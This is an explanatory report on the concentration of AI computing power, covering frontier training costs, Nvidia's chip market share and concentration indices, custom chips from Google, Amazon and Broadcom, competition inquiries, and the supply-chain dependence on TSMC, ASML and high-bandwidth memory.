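# How Concentrated Is AI Computing Power? The Evidence on Chips, Chip Manufacturing and Cloud Infrastructure

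## Why does advanced AI need so much computing power, and who supplies it?

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that computers do to train or run an AI system. People in the industry also use the word for the machines themselves, and they count compute in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Compute is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the only physical one. A few companies design the chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and a small group of data-centre operators owns most of them. Since about 2023, researchers, competition authorities and governments have argued over how concentrated this industry is and whether the concentration gives anyone power over how AI develops.

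Most of today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. In training, a developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. More weights mean more arithmetic for each piece of data, and larger networks generally need more data, so the number of operations rises steeply. Developers accept the expense because more computing power, or compute, has produced better systems. The general performance of language models improves predictably with more compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends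 in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and spending.

Running a finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has around a billion users. In 2025 it used roughly half of its computing power for inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

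AI chips, also called accelerators, do this work by performing many simple calculations at once. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips, and it needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the finest patterns. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins the two in a step known as advanced packaging, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes. The finished chips go into servers, which are installed by the thousand in data centres. The data centres' owners use the computing capacity themselves or rent it out by the chip-hour. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of the capacity they use.

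### What it costs to train a frontier model

Outsiders had few firm figures for the cost of a frontier model until *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from the hardware used. The paper selects 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. All 41 were released between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared. For each model, the paper estimates the chip-hours of the final training run (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran).

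A developer still has the chips when the run is over, so Cottier and colleagues charged the run only for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime. They tied that loss to the pace at which newer chips offer more performance for the money, which works out at a rate of about 32 per cent a year:

cost of run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the value of a chip includes its share of the server and the network around it. A chip worth $10,000 that worked on a training run for a whole year would add about $3,200 to the cost of the run, plus electricity. As a check, the researchers also estimated the cost of the same runs by multiplying chip-hours by what cloud companies charged to rent similar chips. For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), they also estimated the cost of experiments and research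 staff.

By the hardware method, the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million. Estimates based on rental prices grew 2.5 times a year but were about twice as high, as expected when the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. On average, AI chips accounted for 44 per cent of the cost of a run, the rest of the server for 29 per cent, the network connecting servers for 17 per cent and energy for about 9 per cent. Across the whole development of a model, staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, computing hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent.

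These costs are spread over the life of the equipment. Buying the hardware behind GPT-4 outright would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the amount attributed to the training run. A newcomer with no other use for the machines faces a cost closer to $800 million. Extending the trend, Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to keep up.

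Costs of individual models varied widely around the trend line, and the growth rate rose to nearly 3 times a year when the team left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose price it had to guess because Google had never sold them. Later data are also mixed. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database month by month. By July 2026 it had reached roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about eighteen times. On this record, the billion-dollar run is behind schedule. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 estimate. Poleg's chart could easily be missing a more expensive run, because it follows only the most expensive model with a known estimate and most developers now keep their training compute secret.

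OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 was an exception. This may be another reason the largest single run grew slowly, though the company's total spending kept rising.

### Why the final run understates the cost of competing

Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute used to develop a model, including experiments and failed attempts, was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. Later evidence suggests a much larger multiple. According to press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, its 2024 compute bill was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two, which brings the total for research and development to about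 $5 billion. It then estimated the cost, at cloud prices, of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released in that period, the largest of which was GPT-4.5.

Final training runs took about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent, of OpenAI's research compute spending. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The total is approximate because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter, and some of the research will have gone towards later models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied the same method to two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending there, at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and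 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. Final runs would make up a somewhat larger share if measured by operations performed instead of money spent, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

A company that wants to lead therefore has to pay for the research behind a model as well as the model itself, and then for the chips that serve its customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half still goes to research and training, as in 2025, that is about $25 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. For a company that builds instead of renting, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The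 finances of AI*.

Some companies besides the richest technology companies can also raise sums like these. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was at an annual rate of less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it lent before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. A developer with a frontier model can evidently borrow against its prospects, but it is unclear whether one without a frontier model could.

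### Does efficiency lower the barrier?

Better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the operations. Epoch AI's figures show that chip performance per dollar also rises by 49 per cent a year. Together, these rates would cut the cost of matching a $100 million training run to about $11 million after one year and a little over $1 million after two. The sixfold figure is uncertain, and any such estimate depends on the starting model, because a model trained inefficiently is easier to match with less computing power. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved at half that rate, the cost of matching a frontier model would still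 fall quickly.

Followers also save on research. They can read what the leaders publish, infer methods from how a model behaves, or train on its outputs, which is known as distillation. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and with only three companies in the sample, they drew no firm conclusion. The lag is short. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on a measure of cyber skills.

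The best evidence for the objection came from Anthropic in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. He also wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some frontier models, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that several models fell well below it, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

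Performing 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, would take about 110 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. This estimate uses Denain and Wu's method, which divides the number of operations by the speed a chip achieves in practice, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. It assumes that the H100 runs at a quarter of its peak 16-bit speed and rents for $2 an hour. Anthropic spent more than forty times that amount on compute in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to spending $225 million about every two days.

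The same company can therefore spend little on a final training run and still have an enormous compute budget. Despite the credit given to algorithms, Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, and they also need chips to run.

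The objection is therefore right that the cost of matching a given model falls quickly for any developer. But the cost of leading does not fall, because the leaders have the same improvements, often first, and put the savings into more experiments, larger models and more users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the result as a Jevons paradox, in which the price of compute drops but usage grows faster, so total spending rises. The term comes from the nineteenth-century economist who saw coal consumption rise as steam engines grew more efficient. Efficiency would let more developers compete at the frontier only if extra compute stopped giving an advantage, or if most customers were content with last year's model. Even those customers would need chips to run it. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the world's capacity to serve AI output is growing three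 to four times a year, while demand for it is growing about ten times a year.

### Two arguments about the same bottleneck

If compute is expensive, necessary and controlled by a few companies, it can be viewed as either a tool for regulators or a problem for them to address. The two reports that most framed the debate took different views.

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included five people working at OpenAI, argue that governments can use compute to govern AI because it is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can withhold a physical chip. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure and verify how much of it a developer has. Its supply chain also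 runs through very few firms, so a rule can reach nearly everybody by binding only a few of them. Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, for instance through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies. They could also steer chips towards uses they favour or enforce limits, in the extreme through controls built into the hardware.

The same authors warn that such controls carry dangers, including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the centralisation of power, since whoever administers the controls gains power over everyone who needs chips. They propose exempting small-scale computing, using controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance, and adding procedural safeguards. They also name algorithmic progress as a limit on the whole approach, and Anthropic's disclosure bears directly on that point. California's AI safety law, SB 53,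 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish conceded that this threshold can miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news bad for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that because the disclosure refers to "most" Claude models, the strongest may have used more. Compute is still easy to count, but the number of operations in one training run has become a poorer guide to what the model can do. Counting all of a company's chips avoids part of that problem.

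In *Computational Power and AI*, published by the AI Now Institute in 2023, Vipra and Myers West describe the same supply chain as "profoundly monopolized" at key points. They worry about what scarcity allows the owners to do. Start-ups that want to build models must get computing credits or contracts from the large cloud companies, some of which compete with them. The cloud companies have reason to lock customers in, collect rents from them and release products before they are ready. They also profit from the belief that bigger models are better, because they have already paid for the hardware that bigger models need. Here Vipra and Myers West draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe how research ideas succeed because they suit the available machines. They mostly propose remedies from competition policy, including antitrust enforcement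 and rules against discriminating between customers.

Some of their evidence is now dated. They cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for the claim that companies had spent more than 80 per cent of their capital on compute. Epoch AI's analysis of January 2026 found that compute made up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, which is still their largest expense. One of their examples also shows that a dominant cloud company can have power over its customers but very little over its suppliers. Microsoft, which owns one of the largest clouds, had begun to list the availability of chips as a business risk.

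The two programmes conflict. A regulator that wants to monitor or restrict compute can do so more easily with five suppliers than with fifty, so it has a reason to keep the number small. An antitrust authority that broke up the bottleneck would weaken the means of control that Sastry and colleagues describe. Both arguments also require more than a high market share. A supplier is a chokepoint, with power over its buyers, only if they cannot replace it within a few years at any price, and market share alone does not show whether they can.

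### How to measure concentration

Two measures recur in the data. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This lets analysts add up chips of different makes and ages. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, measured in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000.

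Both measures depend on what is counted. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by late 2025 but supplied over 66 per cent of the computing capacity, because its chips are on average more powerful. The first share adds about 2,500 points to the index when squared, and the second adds more than 4,300. Shares of revenue give more weight to companies that charge higher prices, and they leave out most of the value of custom chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres and never sell.

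Annual sales and the installed stock also give different measures of concentration, particularly in a market growing this fast. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace about 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold dates from the last twelve months. If a designer's share of new sales dropped from 80 to 60 per cent and stayed there for a year, it would still account for 68 per cent of the stock. Annual sales therefore reveal a challenger sooner, while the stock better indicates who can train and run models today.

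H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, which leaves out memory and networking. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A ranking by H100-equivalents can therefore undervalue chips with a lot of fast memory.

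## How much of the AI chip market does Nvidia hold?

Nvidia leads the AI chip market by every common measure, but its share ranges from 42 to 88 per cent depending on what is counted. Press reports usually put it at around 80 per cent, as Koh (2026) does in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, citing industry estimates. Epoch AI, which includes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, estimates that Nvidia accounted for about 65 per cent of the computing power shipped at the end of 2025. The two figures are compatible because the first is close to Nvidia's share of spending on AI chips, while the second is its share of computing power.

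### The same quarter by three measures

Epoch AI estimates how many units of each type of chip the designer shipped in a quarter, how much computing power they provide and what they cost. The shares below come from adding up those estimates for July to September 2025, using the lower count for Amazon's chips from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The right-hand column excludes Google and Amazon, leaving only Nvidia, its American rival AMD and China's Huawei.

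| Nvidia's share, third quarter of 2025 | All five designers | Without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 42% | 77% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 64% | 88% |
| Spending on chips | 79% | 87% |

Nvidia takes 79 per cent of the money for 64 per cent of the computing power because its chips cost more for the same amount of computing power. Its B300, the leading chip of late 2025, cost about $43,000 and had the peak speed of two and a half H100s, so buyers paid about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google paid about $12,000 for the newest version of its TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), or about $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Amazon paid about $4,000 for its Trainium2, or about $6,000 per H100-equivalent. These figures somewhat exaggerate Google's and Amazon's savings, because both companies also pay their own chip designers and Nvidia's price covers some server parts.

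All these figures are estimates. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and the database leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which are few. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records large revisions during 2026. Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure, and raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 per cent. If Nvidia and Google are at opposite ends of their ranges, Nvidia's share of computing power in the third quarter of 2025 could be as low as 56 per cent or as high as 71 per cent, which is still well below 80.

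### How concentrated is the market?

Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025. Its Huawei figure matches Epoch AI's table, and its Amazon figure is within 1 per cent of the number implied by Epoch AI's revised count. The last column sums to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
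| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Nvidia's share alone contributes more than twice that. The index could not drop below 1,800 unless Nvidia's share fell below about 42 per cent, even if many small designers split the rest of the market. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, which most buyers could not purchase at the time, the index is about 8,000. The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers, and a firm does not break the law just by being large.

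### Has Nvidia's share fallen?

Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 cover only Nvidia and Google. Nvidia supplied 85 per cent of the two companies' combined computing power that year. Its share fell to 82 per cent in 2024 and 75 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, as Google gained on it.

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia had about 65 per cent of the computing power shipped by all five designers in 2024 and almost exactly the same share at the end of 2025. Google's share rose from 14 to 22 per cent, while AMD's fell from 11 to 5 per cent. Google therefore gained mostly at the expense of Nvidia's smaller rivals, and the concentration index rose slightly, from about 4,600 to 4,800. The press figure of 80 per cent is higher than Epoch AI's 65 per cent because the two measure different things, so the gap does not show a decline over time.

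### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. It includes libraries of ready-made code for the operations that AI models use most. Koh explains that a company that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia. Switching takes work even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster, because engineers have to rewrite parts of the software, tune it for the new chip and test it again.

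Most of that work costs the same whether the company runs a hundred chips or a million. If a rival chip saved $10,000 per H100-equivalent, a buyer of a million would save $10 billion and could easily afford the engineers. A buyer of a hundred would save $1 million, which might not cover the rewrite. CUDA makes switching much harder for small customers than for large ones. Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Trainium.

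Nvidia also sells the network that connects its chips. Most buyers of its Blackwell generation bought the chips in a rack called the NVL72, which joins 72 processors with Nvidia's own links and costs around $3 million. Networking brought in about $20 billion between February and October 2025, or 15.5 per cent of data-centre revenue, according to figures Epoch AI collected. A competitor has to match the whole rack, because a faster processor with slower links may not train a large model any faster.

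Nvidia also has an advantage in supply. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The goods it sold in the quarter to October 2026 cost it about $29 billion, so at that pace the commitments would cover more than three years. While packaging and memory are scarce, orders of this size leave less for other buyers. They would also leave Nvidia with a very large bill if demand fell.

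Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later it announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed at the same time to use Nvidia's chips on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia also rents back chips it has sold to customers, and its own cloud service runs mostly on these. Critics call such arrangements circular because part of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. The arrangements raise demand for Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both since ordered rival chips on a very large scale.

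### The challenge from custom chips

Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centres and rent them out through its cloud. In 2025 it began selling whole systems to outside companies. Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. According to an estimate on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom, the American company that supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was equal to that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

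The doubling in Google's shipments is, on its own, weak evidence that Nvidia is losing ground. It implies that Google shipped about 1 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2026 and 2 million in the third. The second-quarter figure is hardly more than the 976,000 for the last quarter of 2025, so shipments also only about doubled over three quarters. The rest of the market was growing too. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds, total shipments would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents to about 9 million over the same three quarters, leaving Google's share at 22 per cent. That total is an extrapolation, however, and Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026.

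Revenue gives better evidence that Nvidia is losing market share. Broadcom sold $16.7 billion of AI chips in the three months to 2 August 2026, 73 per cent of it from custom chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in almost the same three months, as EconoTimes reported in *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Broadcom's custom chips made up about 12 per cent of the two companies' combined total, up from roughly 8 per cent a year earlier. Nvidia was losing share even though its sales more than doubled over that year and it could still barely meet demand.

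Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, with the computing power of about 940,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic uses 60 to 90 per cent of them. Because one customer uses so many of the chips, their number is a poor sign of wider demand for Trainium, but Anthropic's use does show that a frontier developer can work on chips other than Nvidia's.

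OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, which it developed with Broadcom, began shipping in the summer of 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the chip runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. He also said that it outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at inference and is comparable to the newer Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads. Tan has an interest in a favorable comparison, and a chip that suits one company's models may do worse on another's. Broadcom expects OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno chips in 2027, and plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and another 5 gigawatts in 2027.

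AMD sells chips to anyone, as Nvidia does, so its success would help smaller buyers more. It has also won very large orders. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years, more than the five gigawatts of TPUs that Broadcom plans to deliver to Anthropic in 2027. Oracle planned to start with 50,000 of AMD's MI450 processors in the second half of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

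### Does control spread, or does it move to Broadcom and the largest buyers?

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google at a gross margin of around 60 per cent. Because Broadcom also supplies OpenAI and Meta, much of the business that leaves Nvidia goes to Broadcom. Six customers accounted for most of the 221 per cent rise in Broadcom's AI chip revenue, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*. Some of them need help to pay, so Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. The first $35 billion closed in June 2026.

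But Broadcom seems to have less power over its customers than Nvidia has over its own. Broadcom's customers own their chip designs and write the software, so they can do more of the work themselves or hire another firm. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does much of the work on its Trainium chips itself. Marvell and Alchip, the outside firms that help Amazon, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs.

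Nvidia is therefore losing power mainly to its largest customers. Only a company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can justify designing its own, and an AI developer that doesn't design its own chips can end up relying on a competitor. Anthropic's main alternatives to Nvidia come from Amazon and Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with Claude. A small cloud company or a university gains little from this shift unless Google sells it TPUs on reasonable terms or competition lowers Nvidia's prices.

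Large customers could in principle force those prices down. Three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026, or 44 per cent together, as IT-Times' *Nvidias Klumpenrisiko* (2026) also reported. Nvidia does not name them, and a direct customer can be a server maker that builds machines for several cloud companies, so these figures do not show who ends up using the chips. Nvidia does, however, report that hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, or 56 per cent.

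A year earlier, the hyperscalers' share was about 69 per cent. Their purchases grew by roughly 70 per cent over the year, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled. Nvidia is therefore becoming less dependent on the hyperscalers, which are the customers most able to replace it.

Nvidia's profits show little sign of pressure so far. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) rose from 73.4 to 74.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to its results. The margin should have fallen if large buyers were using their own chips to bargain, but they gain little by threatening to buy elsewhere while every supplier is sold out. Nvidia has forecast a margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the following quarter. This could be an early effect of competition, though more expensive memory and the switch to a new generation of chips would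 also reduce the margin.

### What competition authorities have found

Authorities in the United States, the European Union, France and China have examined Nvidia, but by the end of 2025 only China's had announced a finding against it, and that was preliminary. In 2024, the press reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers. The department had not filed a case by the end of 2025.

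In December 2024, the European Commission approved without conditions Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. That decision covered only the merger and did not clear Nvidia's wider conduct. In September 2023, French officials searched the offices of a graphics-chip company that the press identified as Nvidia. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Such an opinion describes risks in a sector and does not establish that any company broke the law.

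China's market regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law and said it would investigate further. The case concerns conditions that China attached to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, so even a final ruling would not settle whether Nvidia abuses its position in AI chips.

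## How far does AI chip making depend on TSMC and ASML?

TSMC makes and packages the AI processors designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of the others still depends on the same factories. TSMC prints these chips with machines that only ASML sells, and three companies supply the memory for all four designers. Vipra and Myers West in 2023 and Sastry and colleagues in 2024 both pointed to TSMC's lead in advanced chips and ASML's monopoly on the printing machines. ASML still has no competitor, and TSMC's share of the foundry market has grown.

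### From lithography to the finished chip

A factory builds processors in layers on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and exposes the coating to ultraviolet light in the pattern of the circuit. It then develops the coating, which opens gaps in it, and etches away the material under the gaps. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that a chip takes hundreds of steps like these.

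Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires light with a very short wavelength. In an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best older machines use light of 193 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and directs the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Factories without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

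ASML took about two decades to turn this method into a machine that factories could rely on, and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up during that time. A newcomer would also need the mirrors. According to longform.social, ASML gets all its optics from one German firm, Carl Zeiss SMT, under an exclusive arrangement. The site quotes a warning in ASML's annual report that the company could not carry on its business if Zeiss failed to keep up production.

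ASML recorded sales of only 48 EUV systems in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, which would make about 85, and was looking into a similar increase for 2028. Three months later it warned that supply would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI demand* (2026). The number of machines understates the growth in printing capacity, because newer models process more wafers and ASML upgrades machines already in use.

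ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but its gross margin was 52.8 per cent in 2025, while Nvidia's is about 75 per cent. One likely reason is that only a handful of very large chip makers buy the machines, so ASML depends on them too.

TSMC, the largest of those customers, took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung took 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent. Focus Taiwan earlier reported that TSMC's share was 64.4 per cent in 2024 and 69.9 per cent in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share at 73 per cent.

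These shares cover every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and appliances that many foundries can make, and leave out the processors that Intel makes for itself. High shares of that market therefore do not prove that TSMC is a chokepoint. AI chips need the most advanced processes, which the industry labels 5 nanometres and below. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of that capacity, with a range of 85 to 95 per cent. Designers also cannot simply take a finished design to another foundry, because they work from one foundry's technical rules for one process, and a leading AI chip takes a year or more to design.

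High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025. Micron's HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the three months to August 2025, a little over a fifth of the market by Epoch AI's estimates. All three companies have effectively sold out, so a customer that loses one supplier can't switch to another until the others expand production.

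In the last step, TSMC sets the processor and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, and nearly all high-end AI chips use it. The company does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts estimate that it rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. They expected it to reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026.

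### Which component limited production?

A bottleneck, unlike a chokepoint, is whatever currently limits output. To identify the bottleneck, Epoch AI compared the four largest American chip designers' use of each component with world production.

To estimate demand, it started from the number of chips each designer sold and worked out what went into them. For packaging, the calculation is:

CoWoS wafers needed = chips made ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

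For example, if 15 chips fit on a wafer and 95 per cent survive, a million chips need about 70,000 wafers. The calculation for processor wafers also allows for defective processors. The calculation for memory multiplies the gigabytes in each chip by the price per gigabyte. Epoch AI then shifted the demand eight to ten weeks earlier, because factories use the components well before a chip is sold. It also added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China in 2025.

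Epoch AI used different evidence to estimate the supply of each component. For wafers, it divided the revenue TSMC reports for each process by a typical wafer price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers at roughly $20,000 each, which implies 400,000 wafers. Dividing by TSMC's 90 per cent share gives about 445,000 worldwide. For packaging, Epoch AI filled in the months between analysts' year-end estimates. For memory, it relied mainly on manufacturers' figures, which put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

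Epoch AI concluded that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor output. Epoch AI's quarterly dataset gives slightly lower totals, shown here with Nvidia's portion.

| Component | All four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | 10% | 5% | 7% |
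| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 46% | 69% |

Hardly anything except AI chips uses CoWoS or HBM, so AI designers would take most of the supply even in a glut, and a high share does not by itself prove a shortage. The quarterly figures are better evidence. The four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, then 83 to 86 per cent once TSMC had expanded. Meanwhile, their share of the world's HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The bottleneck therefore appears to have moved from packaging to memory during 2025, which is consistent with SK Hynix and Micron having sold out for the year. Quarterly figures are less certain than annual totals because they depend on when Nvidia bought the components in its warehouses.

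Processor wafers were a less strict limit because AI designers share the supply with makers of phone and computer chips. Apple probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined. AI designers can get more wafers by outbidding some of these other customers, but to get more memory they have to wait for new production lines. The 12 per cent figure does not measure how far AI designers depend on TSMC, however, because they would still buy the extra wafers from TSMC.

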